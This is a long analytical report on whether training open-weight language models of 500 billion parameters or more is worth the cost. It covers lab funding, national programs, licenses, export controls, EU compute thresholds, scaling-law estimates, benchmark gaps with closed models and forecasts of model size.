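Mistral AI raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, including 1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million for a data center near Paris. Mistral sells hosted models and custom work to companies and governments, many of which want a supplier that is neither American nor Chinese. Downloadable weights help Mistral win these customers, who can keep using the model if the relationship ends.

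Reflection AI, an American startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 on a promise to build large open-weight models. Nvidia led the round and will probably get some of the money back as payment for chips. Arcee AI took a much bigger risk than Reflection relative to its size. It spent $20 million of the roughly $50 million it had raised on the Trinity models, and one failed run might have ended the company.

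### South Korea's national project

South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build domestic foundation models. The government pledged about 530 billion won ($390 million) and gave the teams access to chips and data, along with help with hiring. It planned to review the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

In the first review, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgment for 35 and user evaluation for 25. Each team also had to show that its model was its own work. In January 2026 the ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud's model processed images with a component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, so the ministry decided that the model didn't meet the independence requirement. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage stayed in, and the ministry later added Motif Technologies, the developer of Motif 3.

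This rule makes the project more expensive. A team could get a good Korean model for far less by continuing to train a Chinese one, as SEA-LION's developers did with Llama for Southeast Asian languages. The government is paying for both the models and the ability to build them in Korea.

SK Telecom leads one of the project's teams and also rented out chips for the government's program from its cluster of more than 1,000 B200s. Renting the chips to train A.X K2 would cost about $8.2 million at the late November price of $9.52 an hour, or about 2% of the pledged total. A medium-sized government program could therefore afford a sparse model of this size, even if it divided its money among several teams.

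Europe's best-known public effort is much smaller in parameters. Universities and a supercomputing center in Switzerland trained Apertus-70B, which has about a seventh of the parameters of a 500-billion-parameter model. But it is dense, and they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

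This is twice the compute used to train Kimi K2 and about four times that used for A.X K2. The Swiss consortium therefore had enough compute to train a sparse trillion-parameter model, but doing so would have been riskier, and far fewer public institutions could have served the model.

### Donated compute

Marin's 535-billion-parameter model depended on compute donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Neither side seems to have put a dollar value on the gift. Marin had its 768 chips for 113 days before training finished, or about 2.1 million chip-hours. At the late November rental price of a B200, that much time would cost about $20 million, roughly as much as Arcee spent on all four Trinity models.

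Jensen Huang said that researchers need models of this scale that they can "build, study, and understand." Nvidia also benefits if academics develop their methods on its hardware, and the two motives are compatible. Marin had previously trained on chips donated by Google, and a project like this depends on a donor's continued interest. Open Athena, a nonprofit that David Siegel and three others founded in 2024, employs all of Marin's full-time engineers.

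The Allen Institute for AI has been the best-known nonprofit developer of fully open models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million over five years, about half from each. That November the institute released OLMo 3, which it had trained from scratch, along with the model's data and code. The largest version has 32 billion parameters, about a seventeenth of Marin's total. The institute doesn't seem to have attempted a model of more than 500 billion parameters, and it's unclear whether it still plans to train new OLMo models from scratch.

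### What a developer gains by giving the weights away

Nvidia and cloud companies gain directly when more people run large models. Moonshot AI advises running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips, and every host that follows this advice has to buy or rent them.

For a lab that sells neither chips nor cloud services, the main gain from releasing weights is attention. The policy blog Interconnected points out that Moonshot AI kept its first Kimi model closed, attracted little interest, and then published the weights of later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of the company until programmers began using those models. This suggests that releasing the weights helped, but the later models were also much better, so some of the attention would presumably have come anyway.

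Publishing can also help with hiring. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that releasing work openly earns a company respect and makes it more attractive to talented people. DeepSeek competes for researchers with much richer companies, so the help with hiring could be worth more to it than the hosting revenue it gives up.

Some labs can't serve all their potential customers themselves. Moonshot AI had to pause new sign-ups after launching Kimi K3, and some companies would never send confidential data to a Chinese service. If other hosts run the model, those customers can still use it.

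Cheap open models also put pressure on competitors to lower their prices. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Fortune. The launch of K3 set off a sell-off in technology stocks. It's hard to show that any lab releases its weights to hurt its rivals, but a company that is behind has less to lose from lower prices than one that is ahead.

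### Other companies can sell the same model

Companies often profit from open-weight models that others trained. Cursor, a coding startup, used Kimi to build its Composer 2 agent. Thinking Machines, another startup, used Kimi K2.5 to write some of the training data for its own model, Inkling. Intermediaries also benefit. In August, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which directs users' requests to different hosts, for $7.5 billion.

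Moonshot AI tightened its license in response. As Willison (2026) explains in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the license for Kimi K2 was the permissive MIT license with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The license that Moonshot AI published with K3 keeps this condition and adds a stronger one:

- A company that sells access to language models, and whose total revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months, needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 commercially.
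- The $20 million includes revenue from affiliates and from unrelated products, so a small hosting business inside a large telecom company would need an agreement.
- The condition doesn't cover companies that build K3 into a specific feature of their own product, or that only pass requests on to another host.
- Internal use is free of both conditions, whatever the size of the company.

A hospital or bank can therefore run K3 for its own staff without paying. A coding company like Cursor could build it into a product and would at most have to display the name. The new condition targets cloud companies, and Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud companies that resell models exceed it.

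Moonshot AI has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which cites Reuters. The companies had not reached an agreement at the time, but Moonshot already had one with the Chinese firm Chinasoft International, according to Outlook Business.

A rough calculation suggests that such a share could pay for a model. If Moonshot AI trained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, the final run would take about 17 million H100 hours at DeepSeek-V3's speed. That would cost about $46 million at $2.74 an hour. With a 30% share, Moonshot AI would recover it once other hosts had sold

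$$\frac{\$46 \text{ million}}{0.3} \approx \$153 \text{ million}$$

of access to K3. This leaves out research, staff and failed experiments, which may well cost more than the final run.

K3's license may also keep prices up. Willison found that seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day its weights came out, and most charged the same as Moonshot AI. The MIT license lets anyone sell DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the model's cheapest host charged less than half of DeepSeek's own peak price for output. But one day of K3 prices is weak evidence, and many of V4-Pro's hosts didn't undercut DeepSeek either.

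### Whether releases are continuing

In 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Mistral AI, Nvidia and Amazon have all released weights for models with more than 500 billion parameters. Demand has also grown. Gillin cites figures from the hosting company Vercel showing that open-weight models grew from 7% of its token traffic last December to 56% in August. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese developers built seven of them. Both services attract programmers who like to switch between models, so these shares probably overstate the use of open models in general.

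However, release terms are getting less generous. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 without the image input that its hosted version has, then kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. Moonshot AI now wants a share of the revenue of companies that host its models.

Rising costs may push other labs the same way. An analyst cited by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to reach 5 trillion to 8 trillion parameters next year, which could multiply spending on computing power. A lab can treat a $10 million training run as marketing, but would find that harder with one costing several hundred million.

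### Export controls and Huawei's chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it banned exports of the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used for V3. It has since relaxed the policy somewhat, and in July 2026 Nvidia began shipping H200s to China under limited approvals, according to a report linked in *DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026).

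Sparse models make these controls less effective at preventing training. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could train Kimi K2 in about 50 days at the speed DeepSeek got from it. A dense trillion-parameter model would take the same cluster more than four years, even at the higher speed Meta achieved with H100s. The controls seem to constrain a lab more when it has to serve millions of users, as Moonshot AI's paused sign-ups suggest.

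Enforcement is also in dispute. A White House official accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If that is true, K3 is a poor example of what a Chinese lab can do within the rules. Constantin criticizes the controls for covering chips but not capital. Two Western banks, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, are helping to arrange Moonshot AI's listing, and so to fund a company whose access to chips Washington is trying to limit.

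Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on them, ran into persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend chips to run the model. DeepSeek's report on V4 describes tests, on both kinds of chip, of the software that carries data to and from the model's experts. These tests show that V4 can run on Huawei's hardware, but not that DeepSeek trained it there.

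The subject is sensitive in China too. In July DeepSeek paused its second funding round after viral posts about alleged comments that apparently touched on China's reliance on Nvidia. For now, training a model of this size entirely on Chinese chips looks possible but harder. DeepSeek's experience suggests that software and reliability matter as much as the chips' speed.

### The American debate over restricting open weights

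In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Much of the concern was about Chinese models, which American companies can download and run without dealing with the developer.

Open-weight models are hard to restrict. Interconnected summarizes an argument by Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, that courts might treat a download as an exempt transfer of information instead of a transaction the government can block. The K3 license weakens this defense because an American cloud company that signs a revenue-sharing contract with Moonshot AI is clearly doing business with it. The Commerce Department could then try to block the contract under its rules on technology from foreign adversaries, or the government could put Moonshot AI on a sanctions list.

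V4-Pro is better protected against this kind of restriction because DeepSeek's MIT license requires no contract. Moonshot AI charges hosts, which makes its American revenue easier to cut off. Companies that run K3 only for their own staff would be less exposed because they have no agreement to cancel.

### The European Union's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model does so if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

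The number of parameters plays no part in the calculation, so a sparse model can be far larger than a dense one and still stay under the threshold:

| Model | Pre-training compute (FLOPs) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 500 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | 300% |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 1,200% |
| Kimi K2, 1.04 trillion parameters | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 30% |
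| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion parameters | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 97% |

A dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter crosses the threshold at about 289 billion parameters. Kimi K2 has more than three times as many parameters, but its training used less than a third of the permitted compute.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost certainly exceeds the threshold. Its $6ND$ estimate is only 3% below it and leaves out attention, post-training and synthetic data generation, while the Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Kimi K3 very probably exceeds the threshold too, since it would cross it after 16 trillion tokens of pre-training, slightly more than Moonshot AI used for K2.

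Below the threshold, developers of open models don't have to supply the technical documentation that the Act requires of closed models, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Models the size of Kimi K2 could qualify for this exemption if their licenses are free enough. A license like K3's probably isn't, because the Commission's guidelines rule out terms that make large users get separate permission.

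## Judging whether the extra size is worth it

Going from a dense model of 500 billion parameters to a dense model of one trillion raises the price of the final run from about $57 million to $228 million on rented H100s. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of what the extra $171 million would buy:

| | 500 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens |
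|---|---|---|
| Loss from limited size, $482.01/N^{0.3478}$ | 0.041 | 0.032 |
| Loss from limited data, $2085.43/D^{0.3658}$ | 0.037 | 0.028 |
| Loss that no model can remove | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total | 1.895 | 1.878 |

Quadrupling the compute lowers the loss by 0.017. Excluding the part that no model can remove, the loss falls by 22%, from 0.078 to 0.061.

This is a long extrapolation. The larger model has 60 times as many parameters as the largest model used to fit the formula, and trains on 40 times as many tokens. The original Chinchilla constants, fitted to the same experiments, give a drop of 0.024 instead of 0.017.

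For a sparse model, both the added cost and the gain are much smaller. By interpolation between Moonshot AI's measurements, adding experts to take a design like Kimi K2 from about 530 billion parameters to 1.04 trillion is worth as much as 24% more compute. By the same dense formula, that much extra compute would cut the removable loss by only about 4%. The extra experts add almost no arithmetic, so most of their cost is the memory to hold them.

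### Why a small drop in loss can matter

A 0.017 drop in loss means the model gives the correct token about 1.7% more probability on average. Most tokens, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket, are easy for any large model, so there is little left to gain on them. If the whole improvement fell on the hardest 1% of tokens, the loss on them would drop by 1.7, and the model would give each one 5.5 times as much probability, for example 55% instead of 10%.

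Long tasks also magnify small differences. If an agent has to get 200 steps right in a row, it finishes 13% of its tasks at 99% reliability per step and 37% at 99.5%.

Both examples are illustrations, because nobody knows in advance which tasks will benefit from a lower loss. Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts could lower a model's loss while making it worse at mathematics. A team therefore also needs evidence from finished models, although it is hard to isolate the effect of size in them.

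### Moonshot AI's argument for growing again

Moonshot AI made the most explicit recent case for size when it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes the argument as a choice between spending compute before deployment, on a bigger model and more data, and spending it afterwards, on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Open developers had moved fast on reinforcement learning and reasoning but had barely scaled up models and data, and most of their models were stuck near one trillion parameters. Moonshot AI expected that as everyone applied similar post-training to base models of similar size, open models would converge with each other and fall further behind the best closed ones. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives the same argument, saying that open models would start to hit a ceiling.

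Apart from its claim about size, Moonshot AI claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. It credits the gain to a combination of new attention and layer connections, a sparser design, and better training and data recipes. The added sparsity probably contributed little. K2 used 8 of 384 experts and K3 uses 16 of 896, which raises sparsity from 48 to 56. By the company's earlier measurements, that would save about 5% of the compute.

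A rough breakdown shows how much of K3's advantage could come from spending more. K3 uses 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2. If it trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is only a guess based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it also saw 2.1 times as much text. Together with the claimed efficiency,

$$3.2 \times 2.1 \times 2.5 \approx 17,$$

so K3's pre-training would be worth about 17 times K2's. That is roughly four doublings, of which the efficiency claim accounts for 1.3. Under that guess, most of the gain came from more arithmetic.

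K3 scored well in independent testing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on its Intelligence Index, ranking it fourth of 580 models, according to codepointer. Claude Fable 5 led with 59.9, and the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. GLM-5.2 is presumably much smaller than K3, since an earlier version, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters.

Moonshot AI's own comparison of the two models is more uneven:

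| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.5 | 91.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.3 | 82.7 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 67.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 46.2 |
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 13.0 |

K3 is barely ahead on short questions and far ahead on long projects. This would be expected if a slight improvement in reliability helped most on long tasks, but post-training on long tasks would produce the same pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.0 on DeepSWE, almost the same as K3, but only 14.0 on SWE Marathon, so models with similar scores on one coding test can differ greatly on another.

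### Progress without growth

Moonshot AI's earlier models are a useful check on its argument, because they improved for months at the same size. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

| Model, about one trillion parameters | Release | ECI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | 142.4 to 152.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
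| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

Six points in less than six months is a large gain, since Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about eight. The ranges overlap, but the three models' scores rose in order of release.

Post-training accounts for only part of the gain. Moonshot AI built K2.5 by extending K2, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes joint pre-training on text and images. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs in total, compared with $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ for K2 Thinking. Still, Moonshot achieved the gain without adding parameters, so K2 was evidently far from the best performance its size allowed in November 2025.

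Two Alibaba models don't give a fair comparison, although their scores look even worse for size. Qwen3-Max, with about one trillion parameters, scored 144.9, while the older Qwen3-235B scored 145.8 with less than a quarter as many. Epoch AI's entry for Qwen3-Max is the ordinary chat version, whereas the smaller model reasons at length before answering. The uncertainty for Qwen3-Max also runs from 139.8 to 159.4, which is wide enough to hide a large benefit from size.

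### Magic's fifty-fold saving

The most serious challenge to spending on size is *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a startup that builds coding models. It reports a base model that matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro's on held-out text with about one-fiftieth of the FLOPs, for about $0.5 million. Magic then trained with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and did better than every open base model it tested.

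It measured loss in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. The test material was private code, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. Lower is better:

| Base model | Total parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Code | Papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | – | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
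| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | $6.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Magic, smaller run | – | about $2 \times 10^{23}$ | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, larger run | – | about $2 \times 10^{24}$ | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

Among the other developers' models, Flash and Pro come closest to a controlled test of size, since DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters and does more arithmetic per token. It is better on all three tests, by 2% on code, 3% on papers and 5% on mathematics, so size helps when the developer and the amount of data stay the same.

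When models come from different developers, other factors matter more than size. Nemotron 3 Ultra has a third of V4-Pro's parameters but is almost level with it on code and research papers and well ahead on mathematics. Flash predicts research papers better than Kimi K2 does, with about a quarter of the parameters.

Magic's price is believable. At the late November rental price for a B200, $0.5 million buys about 53,000 GPU-hours, so each chip would have had to sustain about $10^{15}$ FLOPs per second. Nvidia's engineers reached that speed on the same kind of chip.

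The factor of 50 is more fragile. Magic's last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on its code test by just 0.008 bits per byte, so any other advantage of that size would look like a tenfold gain in efficiency. For example, Magic's training data might resemble the test code more closely in style. Magic tried to prevent this by removing test documents that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data, and by using different software to prepare the tests and the training text. It also asked the hosting company Fireworks to confirm the other models' scores.

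The factor also varies a lot with the subject. Against V4-Pro it is 21 on mathematics papers, 48 on code and 127 on mathematics problems. Magic wants a model for programming and AI research, while DeepSeek had to serve a much wider public. Magic's recipe is weaker on subjects the company gave less priority, such as local news and facts about notable people.

Overtraining could explain a small part of the difference. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 673 tokens per active parameter to make it cheap to run. If 55 were the best ratio for training compute alone, the dense formula suggests that this choice increased the training compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

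Even if some of these effects are large, a 20-fold saving in final training compute would still be remarkable. But Magic achieved it through tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, after early attempts at larger models had repeatedly failed. The $0.5 million doesn't cover that work, so a team without the recipe can't get the same result for that amount.

Loss on held-out text measures how well a model continues text that somebody else wrote. Lowering it also isn't enough to make a finished product, because two base models with equal loss can become agents of very different quality, depending on their post-training.

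Magic's result compares models by compute, and a sparse model can have many parameters on a small compute budget, so the result doesn't show that small models are enough. Magic's larger run beat its smaller one on all three tests, by 4% to 9%, and the company plans to continue scaling. A better recipe gives a team on a fixed budget a better model at whatever size its budget allows.

### Smaller models that beat larger ones

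Marin's Snowball looks like a similar case. Feuer reports that Snowball's base model beats the older Marin 32B with a tenth of the compute and a sixteenth of the active parameters. Marin used the tests it had chosen for the 32B model's launch, so it didn't pick them to make Snowball look good.

However, Snowball has 67 billion parameters in total, twice as many as the model it beat. Marin had already found that switching from dense to sparse saved a factor of 6.7 in its 129-billion-parameter run. If Snowball gained about as much from the switch, better data and other changes would only need to account for another factor of 1.5. Marin 32B was also easy to beat because its training suffered from loss spikes, badly shuffled data and a mid-run change of architecture. Snowball's result is therefore only weak evidence against large models, though it is good evidence for sparse ones.

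The largest *K2-Horizon* model, with 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, is a better argument for staying below 500 billion. *K2-Horizon* reports that at its release in November, the model ranked first or second among the open-weight models in its developers' comparison on most agentic and coding tests, although all but one of the others used more parameters per token.

The 375-billion-parameter model did worse on difficult science and on recall. GLM-5.2 was far ahead on CritPt, which tests advanced scientific problem solving, and a model called Inkling was far ahead on the accuracy part of a factual knowledge test. The 375-billion-parameter model came second on the part of that test that penalizes made-up answers, so it recalled fewer facts but was good at avoiding false answers when it lacked the correct ones. Its weaker recall fits the earlier finding that total parameters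 predict factual recall better than active parameters do. A model that can search the web may not need to recall as much, so this weakness could be tolerable for many agents.

V4-Flash is another example. Its July version beat the April preview of V4-Pro on every agentic and coding test that DeepSeek published, although DeepSeek had "only re-post-trained" it, according to Falcon Internet's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. On those tests, about three months of work on post-training outweighed a 5.6-fold difference in size. The comparison was unfair to Pro, however, because only Flash had the newer post-training. The base models' losses suggest that Pro would win by a modest margin if both had the same post-training.

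### How far open models trail closed ones

By most measures, open models are only months behind those of the largest AI companies, even though these companies have much more compute. This suggests that size is not decisive.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it by taking an open model's score and looking for the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These numbers grow each day until a better open model comes out. The lag on the day of release is easier to compare:

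| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 175 days |

Among these five models, total size is a poor guide to how far a model lags the frontier. The smallest has the second-shortest lag. Active parameter count is a somewhat better guide, because the three models with more than 100 billion active parameters were all closer to the frontier than the other two. However, five models are far too few to prove anything, and the difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro comes from post-training alone.

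Other measurements give longer lags, depending on the test:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October.
- Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- In cybersecurity, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a specialized version of Epoch AI's index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. British government testers put the cyber gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
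- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range, 6 to 18 months, and calls it remarkable that open labs have kept it so stable on far smaller budgets.

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that open developers tune their models to the public ones, deliberately or not. Some gaps are also hard to express in months. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on a test of professional work that uses chess-style ratings, so judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time.

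Size explains at most part of this. Epoch AI's estimates of closed models' compute are speculative, but the differences are large. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, and K2.5 scored 148.2 about half a year later.

A calculation with Moonshot AI's efficiency claim points the same way. The company says it became 2.5 times as efficient in the year between K2 and K3. At that pace, a rival with ten times the compute would stay ahead for

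$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.5 \text{ years}$$

if both labs improved equally fast and scores depended only on pre-training. The measured lag is much shorter. Perhaps open labs improve faster, or the closed labs spend much of their compute on other things. It's also likely that post-training determines much of what these benchmarks measure, and open labs can copy a good idea in post-training more cheaply than they can copy a huge pre-training run.

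### Forecasts of model size

Older forecasts of model size were too high. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implies that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs to train. Extending the rule from GPT-3 to the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B gives a dense model of about 6 trillion parameters, 15 times as large as the one Meta built.

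The Chinchilla law did much better, giving 619 billion parameters for the same budget with the corrected constants. Hoffmann and colleagues were also right that trillion-parameter dense models would make little sense below $10^{26}$ FLOPs. But their law didn't cover the switch to sparse models. If Kimi K3 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a dense model of about 420 billion parameters. Moonshot AI instead built a sparse model with a quarter as many active parameters and nearly seven times as many in total.

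In 2026, the commentator Vladimir Nesov estimated the largest models that leading companies could train and serve in each year from 2023 to 2031. He started with serving hardware. If a rack of chips takes $t$ milliseconds to read its whole memory, half of that memory holds weights, and a model runs across $N$ racks in sequence, then each pass takes about

$$\frac{t(N+1)}{2} \text{ milliseconds}.$$

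Nesov wanted 80 tokens per second for each user and assumed that speculative decoding yields three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its 14 terabytes of memory, so a model can span two racks. With 4-bit weights, two racks can hold about 27 trillion parameters. The same calculation gives 1.3 trillion parameters for H100 servers and 1.1 trillion for H200 servers.

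Those two limits are close to the size at which Moonshot AI says open models had stopped growing. The servers that most users had may therefore explain the stall better than a lack of ambition does. A developer that expects its customers to have linked racks can build a larger model, as Moonshot AI did with K3.

Nesov then estimated training compute from the expected size of data centers, assuming three-month runs at 40% of the chips' 8-bit peak. For 2026 to 2031, he got:

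| Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | $8 \times 10^{28}$ | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | $1 \times 10^{29}$ | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
| 2031 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

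The jump in 2028 comes from Nesov's assumption that models will become sparser. In his projection, they use an eighth of their parameters on each token before 2028 and a thirtieth from 2028, because newer racks will have room for more experts. He takes 240 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio for the sparser models, which gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and 900 trillion tokens for 2028.

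Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens exist, 4.5 times fewer than needed. Studies of repeated data disagree about whether it works better to increase the active parameters or the number of passes over the data, so he multiplies each by $\sqrt{4.5} \approx 2.1$.

The forecast is hard to check so far because companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Its estimates for 2023 to 2025 are reconstructions, and one rests on a rumor about GPT-4. The later rows also depend on a single company having 40 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2030, up from one or two at the end of 2025. If investors won't fund that, the models will be smaller. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) likewise treats the long-term path of open models as a question of economics more than ability.

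Open models are still much smaller than anything in Nesov's table. The largest had 1.04 trillion parameters in July 2025 and 2.8 trillion a year later. At that pace, the largest would have about 7.5 trillion after another year, within the 5 trillion to 8 trillion that the analyst cited by Global Times expects for Chinese models in 2027.

Simple trend lines have a poor record over even shorter periods. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extended a trend to project that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on that date. On that day, Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days.

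### Training from scratch, training smaller or adapting

A team that is thinking about a model of this size should try the cheaper options first:

1. Write tests based on the work the model has to do, and run them on the best existing open-weight models, including some with fewer than 400 billion parameters. Keep the tests private, since public benchmarks seem to flatter open models. If one of the models passes, deploy it.
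2. If the models fail, find out why. Missing knowledge of a language or field calls for more pre-training on suitable text, while poor use of tools calls for post-training. Both can start from existing weights.
3. Train a new model only if adaptation fails, or if the project has a requirement that borrowed weights can't meet. South Korea required its teams to show that their models were their own work. A research project may need to know everything the model was trained on.
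4. Even then, start below 500 billion parameters unless the tests show a clear benefit from size.

Adaptation is very cheap by comparison. Training a model like Kimi K2 on another 200 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times (32.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOPs},$$

or about 32,000 H100 hours at DeepSeek-V3's speed. That costs about $88,000 at $2.74 an hour, 1.3% of the price of K2's final run. Preparing the data and post-training the model again would probably cost more. The team should choose a developer that publishes its base model, as DeepSeek and Mistral AI do, and check the license before it starts.

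In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge with open models, 23% named the difficulty of deployment, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. A larger model might help with quality, but it would cost more to run and be harder to deploy.

A new model of 500 billion to one trillion parameters makes sense for a team that needs broad factual recall without a search tool, or that will serve enough users to keep all its experts in use. The model should be sparse. SK Telecom's budget for A.X K2, about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs and 8.2 trillion tokens, is a reasonable minimum, since it produced a competitive model. If the larger model would leave too little money for serious post-training, a smaller one is the better choice. The smaller V4-Flash, for example, overtook the preview of V4-Pro.

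A dense model of this size is much harder to justify. The final training run for a dense model with one trillion parameters costs more than six times the high estimate for a whole sparse project, and the likely benefit is somewhat better reasoning. A team with $228 million could build the sparse model, post-train it for months, and have most of the money left for a second generation.
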